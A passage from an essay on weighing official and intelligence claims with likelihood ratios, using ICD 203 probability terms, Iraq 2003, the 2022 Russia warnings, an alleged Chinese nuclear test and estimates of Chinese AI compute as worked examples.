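This order often fails. The anonymous official was right that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, while the figure Kessler gave for Huawei in his testimony was about four times too low if he meant its total output. The 2002 estimate on Iraq was badly wrong despite going through a formal review.

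An indictment also doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, since a grand jury only has to find probable cause, a much lower standard than a trial requires. It probably still deserves more weight than any of the other forms when the claim is about how a particular shipment moved. A formal assessment would be much more useful for judging China's total compute, if one were public.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

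Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), specifies which words analysts should use for probabilities. The Director of National Intelligence reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
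| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level describes the basis for a judgement, such as the amount and quality of the sources. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, because she understands coins well. She might judge that a lab likely has Blackwell chips but have low confidence, because the judgement depends on one untested source. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

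However, the directive doesn't define low, moderate and high confidence. National Intelligence University (2024), written around 2019, found that agencies used different criteria. All emphasised source quality, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most products. The paper also gives an example of a combination that makes no sense, in which an analyst judges an invasion almost certain but with low confidence. An analyst with such poor evidence can't justify a probability above 95%.

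The directive covers the intelligence agencies and exempts purely law-enforcement information. So "likely" doesn't necessarily mean a 55–80% probability when a Commerce official says it to Congress or a prosecutor says it in court.

Even in a properly worded assessment, the agency's probability combines its secret evidence with what it already believed, some of which may have come from the same newspapers an outsider reads. The probability alone therefore doesn't supply a likelihood ratio for the secret evidence. If the agency moved from 20% to 80%, that ratio was 16, but if it started at 60%, the ratio was only about 2.7. An outsider who sees "80%" and multiplies her own odds by 4 is treating the agency's entire conclusion as new evidence.

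### Iraq in 2003

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs and drawings of mobile laboratories. Carson said in the University of Chicago's podcast that the speech showed how secrets can become part of a performance.

Several of the tests above would have favoured Powell. He spoke under his own name, gave details, and had a reputation to lose. But the government was preparing for war and chose which evidence to show, and both facts counted against the claim.

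Powell also cited several human sources for the mobile laboratories, but the story depended mainly on one defector. Suppose an outsider had started with a probability of 50% and given each of four sources a likelihood ratio of 3. If the sources were independent, the combined ratio would be 81 and the probability would rise to about 99%. If all four were repeating one person, the ratio would stay at 3 and the probability would be 75%. The public couldn't have known in February 2003 how much the sources overlapped, but it could have allowed for some overlap.

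The outsider also had the UN inspectors' reports. Suppose she started at 70%, because Iraq had once had such weapons and had obstructed earlier inspections. Giving Powell's case a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that to about 88%. If the inspectors were only a quarter as likely to find no stockpiles when Iraq had them as when it didn't, their reports would lower her estimate to about 64%. She would still have wrongly thought Iraq probably had the weapons, but with far more doubt than Powell expressed.

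### Warnings about Russia in 2022

From late 2021, US officials warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. In early February 2022, they said Russia was planning to film a fake attack as a pretext. When a reporter asked for the evidence, a State Department spokesman replied that his statement was the declassified information. Many people remembered Iraq and were sceptical. On 18 February, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russia invaded six days later.

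The US warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine deserved more weight than the comparison with Iraq suggested. If Russian troops had gone home, everyone would have seen within weeks that the officials were wrong. Commercial satellite images had already shown the troops and their equipment, so only the claim about Putin's intentions depended on secret evidence. Suppose an outsider put the chance of an invasion at 40% before hearing the warnings, and thought the warnings were five times as likely if an invasion was coming as if it wasn't. The warnings would have raised that estimate to about 77%.

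But being right about the invasion didn't make the other claims right. No fake film of the kind officials described appeared before the invasion. The warning may have persuaded Russia to drop the plan, or the intelligence may have been wrong, and outsiders can't tell which. Some US officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so an agency that knows what a leader has decided can still misjudge the outcome.

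### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) notes that in 2019 the State Department had written only that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments. China denies the accusation.

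At first, outsiders found no sign of an explosion. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis reviewed public seismic data for the day of the alleged test and saw nothing near Lop Nur, China's test site, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, compared images of the northern tunnels from March and from three days after the alleged test. It found no significant change, but China could have used another part of the site.

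The lack of a clear signal is weak evidence against a test. The international monitoring system can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. DiNanno said China had used decoupling, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang cites estimates that this can make an explosion look up to 70 times smaller in salt and 20 to 40 times smaller in rock, so a 300-ton explosion could look like one of 4 to 15 tons. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the geology suitable because the site is in a salt lake, but Liang points out that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock.

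On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the event's time and its magnitude, 2.75. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded it and that there was very little chance it was anything but an explosion. The organisation that runs the monitoring system confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart but said it couldn't determine their cause from these data alone.

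NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology organisation, also found a signal. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), NORSAR's Ben Dando explained that the waves were consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and only one station recorded it, so it could still have been natural. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: the test was too small for the system to detect, the data centre missed it, or nothing happened. He notes that analysts can now find smaller events by comparing new signals with old ones.

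Yeaw's details helped other researchers know where to look, but finding the signal doesn't necessarily confirm the accusation. If US analysts suspected a test because they had already seen that signal, it isn't independent support for their suspicion.

*US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test* (Cohen and Atwood, 2026) reports that the United States collected more intelligence after the event, and that this was a key part of the case. The government hasn't published that intelligence, and Yeaw wouldn't tell NPR whether it existed. An outsider who gave the claim a 30% chance of being true, and gave the seismic signal a likelihood ratio of 2, would move to about 46%. She might apply a further ratio of 3 and reach 72% if the official statement also reflected good separate intelligence, but she should stay near 46% if it mostly reflected the seismic signal.

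The administration's motives are hard to read. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before making the accusation. The administration also wanted China to join a new arms agreement. But the German institute SWP (2026) argues that renewed US underground testing would help China and Russia more than the United States. That makes inventing a pretext for testing less attractive, though some officials may disagree with the institute.

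The government's later actions also provide some evidence that its worry was sincere. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had been pressing China about nuclear testing in confidential talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The following month, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's sites. Officials who only wanted a talking point would have had less reason to raise the issue privately or to let Chinese visitors into American sites, though the government might have been sincerely worried and still mistaken.

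The United States also set off a chemical explosion underground on 30 September to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). That suggests the US government thinks it could get better at identifying events like the one in 2020.

### Adding a claim to a compute estimate

An outsider who wants to use an official claim in an estimate of Chinese compute can follow these steps:

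1. Split the claim into parts, such as access, ownership, location, number of chips and use, and give each its own probability.
2. Write down the starting probability and the evidence behind it before considering the statement.
3. Look for the earliest report of each part. If later reports may come from the same people, treat them all as one piece of evidence.
4. Use a low and a high likelihood ratio, and keep both results.
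5. Check whether the estimate already allows for the chips.
6. Recalculate when better evidence arrives, instead of multiplying by another ratio as if it were unrelated.

Suppose that before the February statement, an outsider gave a 60% chance that DeepSeek owned Blackwells, 20% that it only rented them, and 20% that it had no access to them. DePue's analysis of the models' weights practically rules out that it had no access, but fits owning and renting equally well. That analysis alone would raise the chance of ownership to 75%.

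She can then ask how much the official's statement adds. He might have heard about rented chips and wrongly described them as DeepSeek's own, so he would not be much less likely to say this if DeepSeek only rented. Suppose he had a 24% chance of saying it if DeepSeek owned the chips and an 18% chance if it rented them. That ratio of 1.33 would raise the probability of ownership from 75% to 80%. His statement no longer noticeably raises the probability that DeepSeek had access to the chips at all.

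Suppose DeepSeek had 2,500 Blackwells, or about 6,250 H100e, and that any it owned were smuggled into China. The outsider shouldn't add these to Epoch AI's 660,000 or ChinaTalk's 452,000, since both figures already include an allowance for unreported smuggling. The claim moves some chips from the unreported part of the total to the reported part. It should change the total only if it shows that the allowance was too small or too large.

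An outsider building her own model from individual cases could count the 6,250 H100e as smuggled in 80% of her simulations and as remotely accessed in the other 20%, so that she never counts the same chips in both channels at once.

An outsider can weigh a claim about a total by updating the probabilities of a range of values. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that smuggled compute is below 400,000 H100e, a 40% chance that it is between 400,000 and 1 million, and a 20% chance that it is higher. An official then says it exceeds 1 million. If he is four times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the three chances become 25%, 25% and 50%. His statement makes the high figure much more plausible, but there is still a 50% chance that the total is no more than 1 million.

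An outsider should also ask where an official's number came from. Officials read public research, so one who says that smugglers have brought in "about 660,000" may be quoting Epoch AI. In that case, treating the official's figure as confirmation would count Epoch's estimate twice.
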